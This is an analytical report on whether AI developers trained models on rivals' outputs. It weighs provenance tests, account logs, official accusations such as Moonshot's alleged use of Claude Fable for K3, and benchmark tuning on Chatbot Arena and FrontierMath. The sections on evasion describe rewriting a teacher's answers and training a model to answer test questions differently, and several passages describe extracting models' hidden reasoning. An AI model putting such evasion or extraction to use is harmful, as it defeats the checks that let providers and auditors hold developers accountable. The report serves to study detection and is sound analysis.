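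The subtraction greatly improves accuracy. Rawat and colleagues distilled 19 small students from three teachers and tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates. Their score, which includes the subtraction, was right every time, while raw prediction was wrong for every student of two of the teachers. The score also correctly identified DeepSeek's R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven public models known to have learned from it.

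In those trials, the teacher is assumed to be one of the candidates. To test whether any distillation occurred, the researchers required the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a calibrated margin on two sets of prompts. This test detected 13 of the 19 students. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, there were no false accusations in 19 results, which is still compatible with a true rate as high as 15 percent. They then calibrated the margin without any students of the teacher in question, as an investigator would have to do for an unfamiliar teacher, and 5 of the 19 results were false accusations.

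The method also depends heavily on the teacher's written reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they no longer identified it as the teacher of any of the public models. This is a problem for outsiders who want to test whether Claude was the teacher, because Panfilov and colleagues had to extract Claude's reasoning before they could compare it with K3's.

Kimi K2.6 would be a natural choice of predecessor for K3. Subtracting its score would remove whatever Kimi models had already picked up from Claude, which suits an accusation about Fable. But if Fable and an older Claude model were both candidates, they would probably score almost equally, and the test might find nothing because neither led by enough.

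Rawat and colleagues also tested R1 and found OpenAI's o1 and an Alibaba model near the top of the ranking, a result they call preliminary. The ranking alone can't show whether R1 learned from o1, the Alibaba model, or a third model that influenced all of them. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the work through gifts and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

### Copied weights and copied answers

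Many tests of descent check whether one developer built its model from another's parameters, or weights, rather than whether it used an undisclosed technique. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the new model still behaves like the old one in many ways. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way an unrelated model usually does not. The investigator then counts how often the suspect model picks the same wrong options. In 770 comparisons among 56 public models, the test identified 87.8 percent of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

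A model can get its starting weights from one company and the answers it trains on from another. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) gives the example of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own model, R1. A perfect test for weights would trace the model to Alibaba, while a perfect test for distillation would trace it to DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction in their benchmark, where they list a Mistral model distilled from a DeepSeek derivative as a relative of Mistral.

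So a positive result from a test for weights doesn't show whether a developer trained on a rival's outputs. A developer can fine-tune Llama with or without Claude's answers, and Stemma would find Llama's weights in both cases. A negative result doesn't rule out distillation either, because the developer could have trained its own weights from scratch on a rival's answers. Kratsios accused Moonshot of training on Fable's outputs, so a Stemma comparison of K3 with Fable would test a different accusation.

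### Using the teacher's random choices

The next test doesn't need unrelated models for calibration, because it relies on the random order of the original model's training data. Developers usually shuffle this data, and language models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. A model built from the original's weights should therefore predict texts from late in the original's training slightly better. An independent model should not show this pattern, even if its developer trained it on the same texts in a different order.

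Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) turn this into a test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. They draw a random sample of the original's training texts, measure the probability the suspect assigns to each one, and calculate the correlation between these probabilities and the order in which the original was trained on the texts. If the suspect is independent, every order was equally likely, so they know exactly how often chance would produce a correlation of a given size.

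The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. For an independent model, the correlation over *n* texts has a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. With 1,000 texts, a correlation of 0.02 is 0.6 standard deviations above zero and could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 texts, it is 6.3 standard deviations above zero, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests.

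Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open research models. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. One widely used Pythia model also appears to have been mislabelled. It was supposedly trained on a deduplicated version of its dataset, but the test matched it to the order of the data in the version with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

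The investigator needs to know the order in which the original model saw its training data, which companies rarely publish. The investigator also needs the suspect model's token probabilities, or enough queries to estimate them. The researchers suggest that a company could disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles in its training data, so that outsiders could check the result.

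The fine-tuned models in these trials all inherited the original's weights. It is unknown whether the order of the original's training data would leave a trace in a student that learned only from the original's answers, but a version of the test that uses text alone gives reason to doubt it. The researchers used the order of a Pythia model's first 100,000 training steps to test text that the model wrote at different stages. With 19.2 million tokens written at step 100,000, the median p-value was 0.00026, but after another 43,000 steps of training it was 0.29, so the trace had almost disappeared from the model's own writing.

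A teacher's developer can also add randomness on purpose with a watermark. The developer picks a secret random list of tokens and trains the model to use them slightly more often. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, watermarked two models, had each continue 40,000 text openings, and trained a Llama student on each model's output. Their detector flagged 79 percent of the texts from one student and 81 percent from the other. This trace does survive training on outputs, but only if the developer adds the watermark before anyone collects those outputs.

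### Testing many possible teachers

Comparing a suspect model with many possible teachers raises the chance of a false match. With 20 teachers, a false positive rate of 1 percent for each, and independent errors, the chance that a model descended from none of them matches at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. The chance is smaller if the teachers resemble each other, because false matches then tend to occur together.

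The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. With 20 possible teachers, allowing each a false positive rate of 0.05 percent keeps the total at about 1 percent. This is equivalent to multiplying each p-value by 20. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ would rise only to 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the lowest p-value that Chen and Du's test can give would rise from 0.02 to 0.4. To achieve a corrected p-value of 0.01, their test would need 1,999 independent comparison models for each teacher. An investigator who names a single teacher before testing needs no correction. The correction is necessary if the investigator tries 20 and reports only the match, but readers can't apply it unless they know about the other 19.

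A model can also have several sources. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) return a set of possible sources. They give the suspect and all the candidates 100,000 unfinished sentences and measure how much each candidate's continuations differ from the suspect's. If one candidate is closer than chance would explain, they move it into the set and test the remaining candidates again. They stop when none stands out. They estimate what chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling the measured distances among the candidates.

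In one trial, two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors of the suspect. The set contained both ancestors 96 percent of the time and had 2.1 members on average, so it included an average of only 0.1 to 0.2 wrong models. When Qiu and colleagues applied older tests to one candidate at a time, false matches accumulated as they added candidates.

The mathematical guarantee, however, is about missed sources. The set will contain every true source with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, but a set that named all 50 candidates would also meet that standard. The guarantee suits an auditor who wants a short list for closer inspection, but the 95 percent is not the probability that a particular company in the set is a source. Like Stemma, the method looks for inherited weights, so it would need new trials before anyone could use it to look for a model's teachers.

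### Choosing the right null hypothesis

All these p-values are calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis describes an innocent model. Full independence from the teacher describes an innocent model poorly, because any model trained on recent web pages has learned from text written by other models. Rejecting independence may therefore show only that the suspect model was trained on recent web pages.

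Rawat and colleagues tested whether models that had learned from OpenAI's o1 shared its preference for unusual characters, which o1 and o3 use more often than most models. All four students distilled from o1 had the preference. A version of Google's Gemma 3 also had it (p = 5 × 10⁻¹¹), although the researchers had included that model as a control because they did not expect it to have learned from o1. Its preference was about two thirds as large as the smallest among the students. The low p-value shows that Gemma's preference was real, but not that it came from distillation.

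Suppose an investigator sets a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of models that have read no AI-written text, which gives a false positive rate of 1 percent. If ordinary web pages raise an innocent model's score by one standard deviation, its chance of exceeding the threshold is 9 percent. Using four times as many test questions makes this worse, because the test becomes more likely to reject the null hypothesis that the model has read no AI-written text, which is false even for this innocent model. The random variation falls by half while the effect of the web pages stays the same, so the effect is now two standard deviations. With the threshold still at 2.33 standard deviations, the false positive rate rises to 37 percent.

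Te Lintelo and colleagues found that a detector's false positive rate depends on which innocent text is used to set its threshold. When they set the threshold for a 1 percent false positive rate using only text from the model without its watermark, the detector flagged up to 4.7 percent of human-written text. They therefore calculated a threshold for each of four kinds of innocent text and used the highest. The detector still flagged 1.4 and 1.3 percent of the texts from control students, which were models trained on the same teachers' output without the watermark. This excess could easily be chance, since if the true rate were 1 percent, about one in seven samples of 1,000 texts would reach 1.4 percent. The researchers nevertheless advise anyone who tests distilled models to include text from such students when setting the threshold.

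These rates apply to single texts, but the same errors in a test of whole models would change its conclusions. The table assumes that the test still detects 90 percent of distilled models.

| Actual false positive rate | Probability of distillation from a base rate of 50% | From a base rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 83% |
| 1.4% | 98% | 77% |
| 4.7% | 95% | 50% |
| 9% | 91% | 34% |

A better null hypothesis describes what the accused developer would have done if the accusation were false. For the claim that Moonshot distilled Claude, the comparison models should come from the same period and be trained on similar web pages, and some should also be trained on the output of other companies' models. None of Chen and Du's independent models was trained on an AI's reasoning, so a suspect model trained on a different teacher's output might also have scored higher than all of them. For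 the claim about Fable, some comparison models should be trained on the output of older Claude models. If K3 scored no higher than those, the test would not support the accusation.

Watermarks solve part of the problem, because a model that was never trained on the marked text should not favor the secret tokens, whatever else it was trained on. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes another test for whether a model learned from a watermarked teacher, and reports that the false positive rates matched the intended ones on models that had not learned from that teacher. A strong result would rule out coincidence, but the developer could still have got the marked answers from the web or a supplier.

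### Developers that try to evade the test

*Stemma* assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to detect the test questions or answer them differently. A developer that knew where the questions came from could train its model to answer that kind of question differently. Zhang and colleagues also warn against using a score as the only basis for an accusation.

A simpler way to try to evade tests for distillation is to have another model rewrite the teacher's answers before training. When Chen and Du tried this, the suspect models' scores fell, and they fell further when a different company's model did the rewriting. The test still caught all of them, but it used only 20 comparison models of each kind, so the false positive rate was about 5 percent. Rawat and colleagues did not test rewritten answers and do not know whether their method would identify the original teacher, the model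 that rewrote its answers, or neither.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, show that evasion can even make a test point to the wrong source. They trained a model on paraphrased patient-doctor conversations from a medical website, then applied an existing test in which a lower score suggests that a text was in the training data. The website's conversations scored 0.411, while conversations written by ChatGPT, which they had not used in training, scored 0.115. The ChatGPT conversations were simpler and therefore easier to predict. This test subtracts the predictions of a reference model, as Rawat and colleagues do, so the subtraction doesn't always correct for some texts being easier to predict.

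Huang and colleagues designed a test for cases where a trainer tries to hide the use of protected data. It compares the vocabulary and meaning of the suspect model's outputs with those of the protected data, on the theory that a trainer can't remove both similarities without losing what made the data valuable. They report that it works despite paraphrasing and distillation. Because the test detects the use of a particular dataset rather than a particular teacher model, Anthropic would have to supply the answers it believes Moonshot collected.

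Evasion weakens a negative result much more than a positive one. If a test catches 90 percent of distilled models and wrongly flags 1 percent of others, a negative result lowers the probability of distillation from a base rate of 50 percent to 9 percent. If evasion reduces the share caught to 30 percent, a negative result lowers the probability only to 41 percent, while a positive result still raises it to 97 percent.

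## Account logs and official accusations

Tests on a finished model can suggest that it learned from Claude's answers, but they can't show who collected those answers. The provider, which runs the teacher model and sells access to it, may be able to find out. For each account, it can see the payment method, network addresses, request times, and full text of the prompts and answers. Outsiders can't see these records unless the provider publishes them.

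The provider cannot see what a customer does with an answer after it leaves the provider's servers. The log is the same whether the customer reads the answer, passes it on, deletes it or trains a model on it.

### From an account to a trained model

An accusation based on account logs needs five inferences:

- Coordination: the same people run a group of accounts.
- Operator: a particular person or organisation controls the group.
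- Developer: the operator works for the named AI company.
- Collection: the operator saves the answers as data.
- Training: the company trains a particular model on them.

Coordination among accounts is the easiest thing to establish. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that American agencies advise providers to look for, such as nonstop use and coordinated behaviour among accounts. An ordinary automated product also runs nonstop and sends similar prompts thousands of times, but its owner has little reason to spread them over hundreds of accounts.

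Identifying the operator is harder because resellers stand between the provider and the final customer. Anthropic describes one proxy network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and also carried requests from unrelated customers. Linking the operator to a developer usually requires more personal evidence, such as an employee's name, and even then the employee may only have been using Claude to write code.

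A user who prompts a model for the reasoning behind each answer, in a fixed format, for thousands of problems may be collecting training data, since someone who wants a problem solved needs only the answer. Training on that data is the hardest step to infer, because it happens on the developer's own computers.

A larger log adds little support for the later inferences. Suppose an investigator is 99 percent sure of coordination and, assuming each previous inference is correct, 95 percent sure of the operator, 90 percent of the developer, 85 percent of collection and 70 percent of training. The probability that all five are correct is about 50 percent. Millions of additional exchanges might make coordination certain, but the overall probability would rise only to about 51 percent.

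### Anthropic's accusation of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, citing network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms.

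The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. Some prompts gave Claude a completed answer and asked it to write out reasoning that could have led to that answer. Others asked it to grade answers against a rubric, producing grades that can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic counted "hundreds" of accounts. If that means 500, each sent an average of 6,800 exchanges, which a programmer using a coding agent could reach in weeks, so the volume doesn't rule out ordinary engineering work. Moonshot's later attempt to reconstruct Claude's reasoning is a stronger reason to suspect it was collecting Claude's outputs, because a programmer has little use for such a reconstruction.

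Anthropic's evidence about MiniMax comes closest to showing use in training. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was working on, and found that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Ordinary customers also want the newest model, so that switch may be weaker evidence than it looks. If 60 percent of developers collecting training data would move that much traffic within a day, and 20 percent of other large customers would too, the likelihood ratio would be 3. If 50 percent of other large customers would do so, the ratio would be only 1.2. Anthropic could calculate the real percentage of other large customers from its own records and publish it without identifying any of them.

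The February accusation came months before K3 and Fable were released, so it can't show that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable. If Anthropic's attribution is right, the accusation does make it more likely that Moonshot was willing to collect Claude's answers.

### Later accusations and the replies

OpenAI made its accusation eleven days before Anthropic did. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI's letter of 12 February to a House of Representatives committee accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs for distillation. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI also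 said Chinese developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competing ones. That phrase describes what the answers could be used for, so it is stronger evidence that they were collected than that they were used for training.

#### Alibaba

In June, Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about Alibaba. Business Standard reports that the letter attributed nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. Alibaba denied the accusation.

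Anthropic's September report gave a much larger figure for Alibaba, 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap by five weeks, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice. The number of accounts also differs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) puts the September number at more than 3,500, or roughly 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with about 1,150 in the June letter. This difference suggests that Anthropic was counting different things.

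The September accounts all used one fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), and Anthropic treated this as proof of a single coordinated effort. A shared prompt is very good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show that Alibaba was responsible. Anthropic also alleges that the reasoning was used to train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

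#### Moonshot

In the ten-day episode that Anthropic's September report describes in detail, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude. That is about 1.3 percent of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the company, assuming it counted requests and exchanges the same way, so most of the total must have come from busier days or other kinds of use.

Kimi's customers received Claude's answers, so Moonshot may have forwarded their requests to serve them rather than to train a model. Anthropic says Moonshot also saved answers and recovered Claude's hidden reasoning, which is evidence that it collected data. But the 23 million exchanges were not necessarily all training examples.

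On 30 September, OpenAI added its own account in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The attempts began at a low level in early July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, and OpenAI found similar prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether all the operators belonged to the same group.

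Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful" and did not say how many users were linked to Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, adds that the company offered no hard evidence for the connection. The requests alone cannot establish that connection, because Panfilov and colleagues were extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models in early July for a research paper.

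The dates also limit what OpenAI's findings can show about K3. Moonshot had already tested the model and announced it on 16 July, more than a week before the peak, so the answers from those two days came too late to help train it, though they could have helped train a later model. Some press reports went further than OpenAI had. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, wrote that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve its own models. OpenAI had called the activity "consistent with" distillation, attributed part of it to people associated with Moonshot, and left open whether it had worked.

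#### The American agencies

The strongest claim about K3 comes from the NSA, CISA and FBI. In their joint advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. The White House had made the same training claim in July, and the agencies give no source for it.

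Two days later, Anthropic said that only one of the distillation cases in its report involved Fable or its similarly advanced Mythos models. According to Infobae, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, targeted Fable but gave up because the model's defences were too strong, and switched to Opus 4.6. Anthropic's published cases therefore do not support the agencies' claim about Moonshot. They do not refute it either, because Anthropic published only selected cases, and the agencies may have got their information about Fable from a cloud company or a source inside Moonshot.

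The advisory has errors that a reader can check. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September. The list for Moonshot includes one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI allows others to use freely.

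These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully, though the accusation about Fable could still be true. Fable 5 is the only model on Moonshot's list that came out after 2025. The agencies may have added it from a separate source, in which case the evidence about the older models would do little to support the accusation about Fable.

The table shows the furthest claim in each case and the main basis that the accuser has made public.

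| Case | Furthest claim | Main published basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on DeepSeek, February | Collection, with training as the purpose | Metadata traced to researchers, requests for written-out reasoning |
| Anthropic on Moonshot, February | Collection, with training as the purpose | Metadata matching senior staff, attempts to reconstruct reasoning |
| Anthropic on MiniMax, February | Training of a model not yet released | Metadata, timing that matched product plans |
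| OpenAI on DeepSeek, February | Collection | Accounts associated with employees |
| Anthropic on Alibaba, June and September | Training of three Qwen models | One prompt shared across accounts |
| Anthropic on Moonshot, September | Training, with no model named | Forwarded requests, recovered reasoning |
| OpenAI on Moonshot, September | Attempted collection by people associated with the developer | Similar prompts across accounts |
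| NSA, CISA and FBI on Moonshot, September | Training of K3 on Fable 5 | None given |

### Weighing evidence that the accuser withholds

A reader who cannot see the evidence has to estimate how often the accuser would make such a claim if it were false. Suppose a cautious accuser names 40 percent of the developers that distilled its model and 4 percent of those that didn't. Its accusation has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability of distillation from a base rate of 40 percent to 87 percent. An accuser that gains from naming rivals might name 80 percent of the developers that distilled its model and 20 percent of those that didn't. Its accusation has a likelihood ratio of only 4, which raises the probability from the same base rate to 73 percent.

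#### The accusers' interests

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and both want things from the government they are addressing. In its February post, Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. In its letter about DeepSeek, OpenAI also pointed out how quickly China is adding electricity capacity, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

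Both companies are also preparing to sell shares to the public. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* puts their private valuations at about $922 billion for OpenAI and $1.27 trillion for Anthropic. Distillation is a reassuring explanation for investors of why cheaper Chinese models are so close behind. But it also implies that competitors can copy an expensive product through ordinary customer accounts, so the companies have commercial reasons both to allege distillation and to avoid alleging it.

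These interests matter most where the accuser has to use judgement. Anthropic needs little judgement to count the exchanges on a set of accounts, but more to decide which company was behind the accounts. It needs even more to claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, because account logs can't establish how much those models contributed.

Admissions that weaken an accuser's case deserve extra weight. OpenAI conceded that the attempts on its models may have failed. In July, soon after the White House had accused Moonshot, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to make the same accusation on his company's behalf, saying it was "too early" to judge. Anthropic disclosed that only one distillation case in its September report involved a model of Fable's class, when omitting this would have let readers assume that the report confirmed the story about Fable.

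Critics also point to the accusers' own use of other people's work. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. The settlement may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it is irrelevant to whether Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers.

#### Whether a second source is independent

A second accusation adds a lot if the second accuser has its own evidence, and nothing if it repeats the first. Suppose two accusers each name 80 percent of the developers that distilled and 20 percent of those that didn't. If they work independently, the combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 4, or 16, and a base rate of 40 percent rises to 91 percent. If the second merely repeats the first, the ratio stays at 4 and the probability at 73 percent. If there is a 50 percent chance that the second only repeats the first, the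 ratio is

(0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8)) / (0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)) = 6

and the probability is 80 percent.

The accusers in this dispute share a lot of information. Anthropic said in February that it was passing technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI shared its findings on Moonshot with the government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) carries the same date as Anthropic's February post. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* says that Anthropic "separately" documented the conduct of three companies named in the advisory, but this may not be independent confirmation, because the agencies could have been relying on Anthropic's own logs.

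They probably had other sources. The advisory names StepFun, which Anthropic did not accuse in February or September, and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic named in September. The claim about Fable also appears to come from outside Anthropic's published findings. But that leaves the American government as the claim's only known source, because the White House and the agencies are not independent of each other.

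OpenAI's findings about Moonshot are more independent of Anthropic's, since each company examined traffic to its own models. Together, the findings make it more likely that people connected with Moonshot tried to extract reasoning from American models in the summer of 2026, but they are not two sources for the claim about Fable and K3. OpenAI's February letter adds little to the case against Moonshot or MiniMax because its specific accusation concerned DeepSeek, although Just Security treats the letter as corroborating Anthropic's findings.

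#### Private briefings

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open-weight models, distinguishes the public evidence from reported private briefings. Someone who has attended a briefing may reasonably be more confident than the public, who can observe only that attendees seem convinced.

How much weight an official's accusation deserves depends on the briefing behind it. An official who saw account records and questioned the people who compiled them is a better guide than one who heard a summary. It also matters whether anyone in the room looked for innocent explanations, because the accused developer was presumably absent. If ten officials were all convinced by the same briefing, their agreement is still based on one body of evidence.

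Shen reports that some people who know the field but had no access to the evidence were unconvinced in July. Their doubts do not directly contradict the officials' confidence, since the two groups were judging different evidence. A reader with only the public evidence can allow that the private evidence may be strong, but shouldn't assume that it is conclusive.

### What an accuser could publish

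Providers have good reasons to withhold some of their evidence. Full logs contain customers' conversations, and explaining exactly how investigators linked the accounts would help the next operator avoid detection. An intelligence agency may also need to protect a source. But these reasons don't cover all the evidence that would help outsiders.

The most useful figure in the dispute over K3 would be the number of exchanges Moonshot had with each Claude model each week. A count for Fable before K3's release would help test Randy Xian's argument that there was too little time, without revealing any prompts or methods. Anthropic could also test its attribution method on accounts whose owners it already knows and report how often the method is wrong. An outside auditor could examine the records confidentially and publish only a conclusion.

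Anthropic could test directly whether Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, because it has the logs and Moonshot has published K3's weights. For each prompt from the suspected accounts, Anthropic has the answer that Claude sent. It could generate a second answer with the same version of Claude and the same settings, and keep that one private. The two answers would differ only in that Moonshot could have trained on the first. If it didn't, K3 should assign the first answer a higher probability in about half of the pairs.

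Suppose Anthropic compares 10,000 pairs. By chance alone, K3 would find the answer that Claude sent more probable in about 5,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 50. If K3 finds it more probable in 5,300 pairs, the result is six standard deviations above that average, which would happen by chance about once in a billion tests.

This comparison would avoid several problems with other tests for distillation, because Claude's general style, older Claude models and ordinary web text would affect both answers equally. A positive result could still occur if Kimi's customers had posted the answers online, or if Moonshot had bought them from a supplier. A negative result would be weaker evidence, since Moonshot could have rewritten the answers, or the training could have left a trace too faint to detect. Anthropic would need to publish only the totals, but an auditor should repeat the test because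 outsiders could not.

### What a denial is worth

A denial is stronger evidence when it is specific enough for someone to disprove. The Chinese government could have called the accusations unfounded regardless of what Moonshot had done. Its claim that the accusations also lack a legal basis doesn't settle whether Moonshot trained on a rival's answers, because a developer could do that without breaking any Chinese law.

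Alibaba's reply is better evidence because it denies a particular act, training on the outputs of proprietary models, and one internal document or former employee could prove it false. Suppose 50 percent of innocent developers would issue such a denial and 20 percent of guilty ones would take the risk. The denial would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and would lower a 73 percent probability of guilt to 52 percent.

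Alibaba's statement does not deny that its employees used Claude. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used the model for research and to build internal training systems. The two companies could agree that much of the traffic was real and still disagree about whether Alibaba used it for training. Anthropic cannot see that in its logs.

Moonshot has been less specific. According to Tom's Hardware, it denied in July that K3 was the product of distillation. The denial could mean that K3's training data contained none of Claude's answers, or only that K3 was more than a copy of another model. Xian's argument about timing is easier to check, but it covers only Fable, not the older Claude models. Moonshot's silence in September is weak evidence either way, because lawyers often advise companies to say nothing whether or not they are guilty.

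A more useful denial would cover every Claude model, K3's whole training period and any data that Moonshot bought from suppliers. Moonshot could support this denial by letting an auditor search K3's training data for answers that Anthropic had logged. The auditor could report the number of matches without showing either company the other's data.

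## Benchmark tuning and unreleased internal models

Anthropic could investigate Moonshot because the requests passed through Anthropic's servers. Rivals have no server logs to check when a developer tunes a model to a benchmark or builds it with help from a stronger model it keeps private. Outsiders have to rely on other evidence, such as the benchmark operator's records, odd patterns in the scores, and statements by the developer's staff.

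### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. On the usual scale, a model with score *A* beats a model with score *B* with probability

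1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the operator let some developers test many versions of a model anonymously and publish only the one they preferred. The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To count the private versions, they used about 5,800 battles they collected from the site between January and March 2025 and the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

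This is an unusually successful attribution. The researchers applied the same method to the same records for every developer, so Meta's count can be compared with its rivals'. Models sometimes misstate their identity, but most do so too rarely to account for the difference between 27 and 10. The true numbers are probably higher, because a sample of 5,800 battles can miss versions that seldom appeared.

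Meta's gain is less certain because the researchers could not see the private versions' scores. Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions raises the published score even if all are equally good, since each score depends partly on which users happened to vote. If luck gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher-scoring of two equally good versions will on average score about 6 points above its true strength, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20 points.

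Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with margins of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the effect, but their paper is inconsistent about its size, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Selection clearly inflates scores, but nobody outside Meta and the operator can tell how much it inflated Meta's.

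The paper's findings about OpenAI mainly concern data. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 percent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. They established that Meta used private testing, but did not show that OpenAI or Google trained on the Arena prompts they received.

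*Our response*, by the leaderboard's operator, Arena, disputes several of the paper's figures, such as the share of open models. Arena put that share at 40.9 percent and said the researchers had put it at 8.8 percent. Much of the gap seems to come from definitions, because the paper assigns 8.9 percent of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7 percent to open-weight ones, or 38.6 percent together. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and its researchers began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than proprietary ones. Arena wants developers and the public to trust its rankings. It could settle how many private versions each developer tested by publishing the counts from its logs.

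### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, when the previous best was about 2 percent. The public then learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had obtained many of the problems and solutions before the announcement. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

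The mathematicians had reason to feel misled. The forum post that raised the issue, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, reports that they were told not to discuss the problems by email or write them in shared online editors, for fear of leaks. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits that the organisation announced the partnership without explaining OpenAI's access to the data, and promises to disclose such arrangements from the start in future.

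OpenAI therefore certainly had access to the problems, and no rival is known to have had it, but access doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on them. The secrecy is also weak evidence of training, because a company might hide its funding just to make a benchmark look independent.

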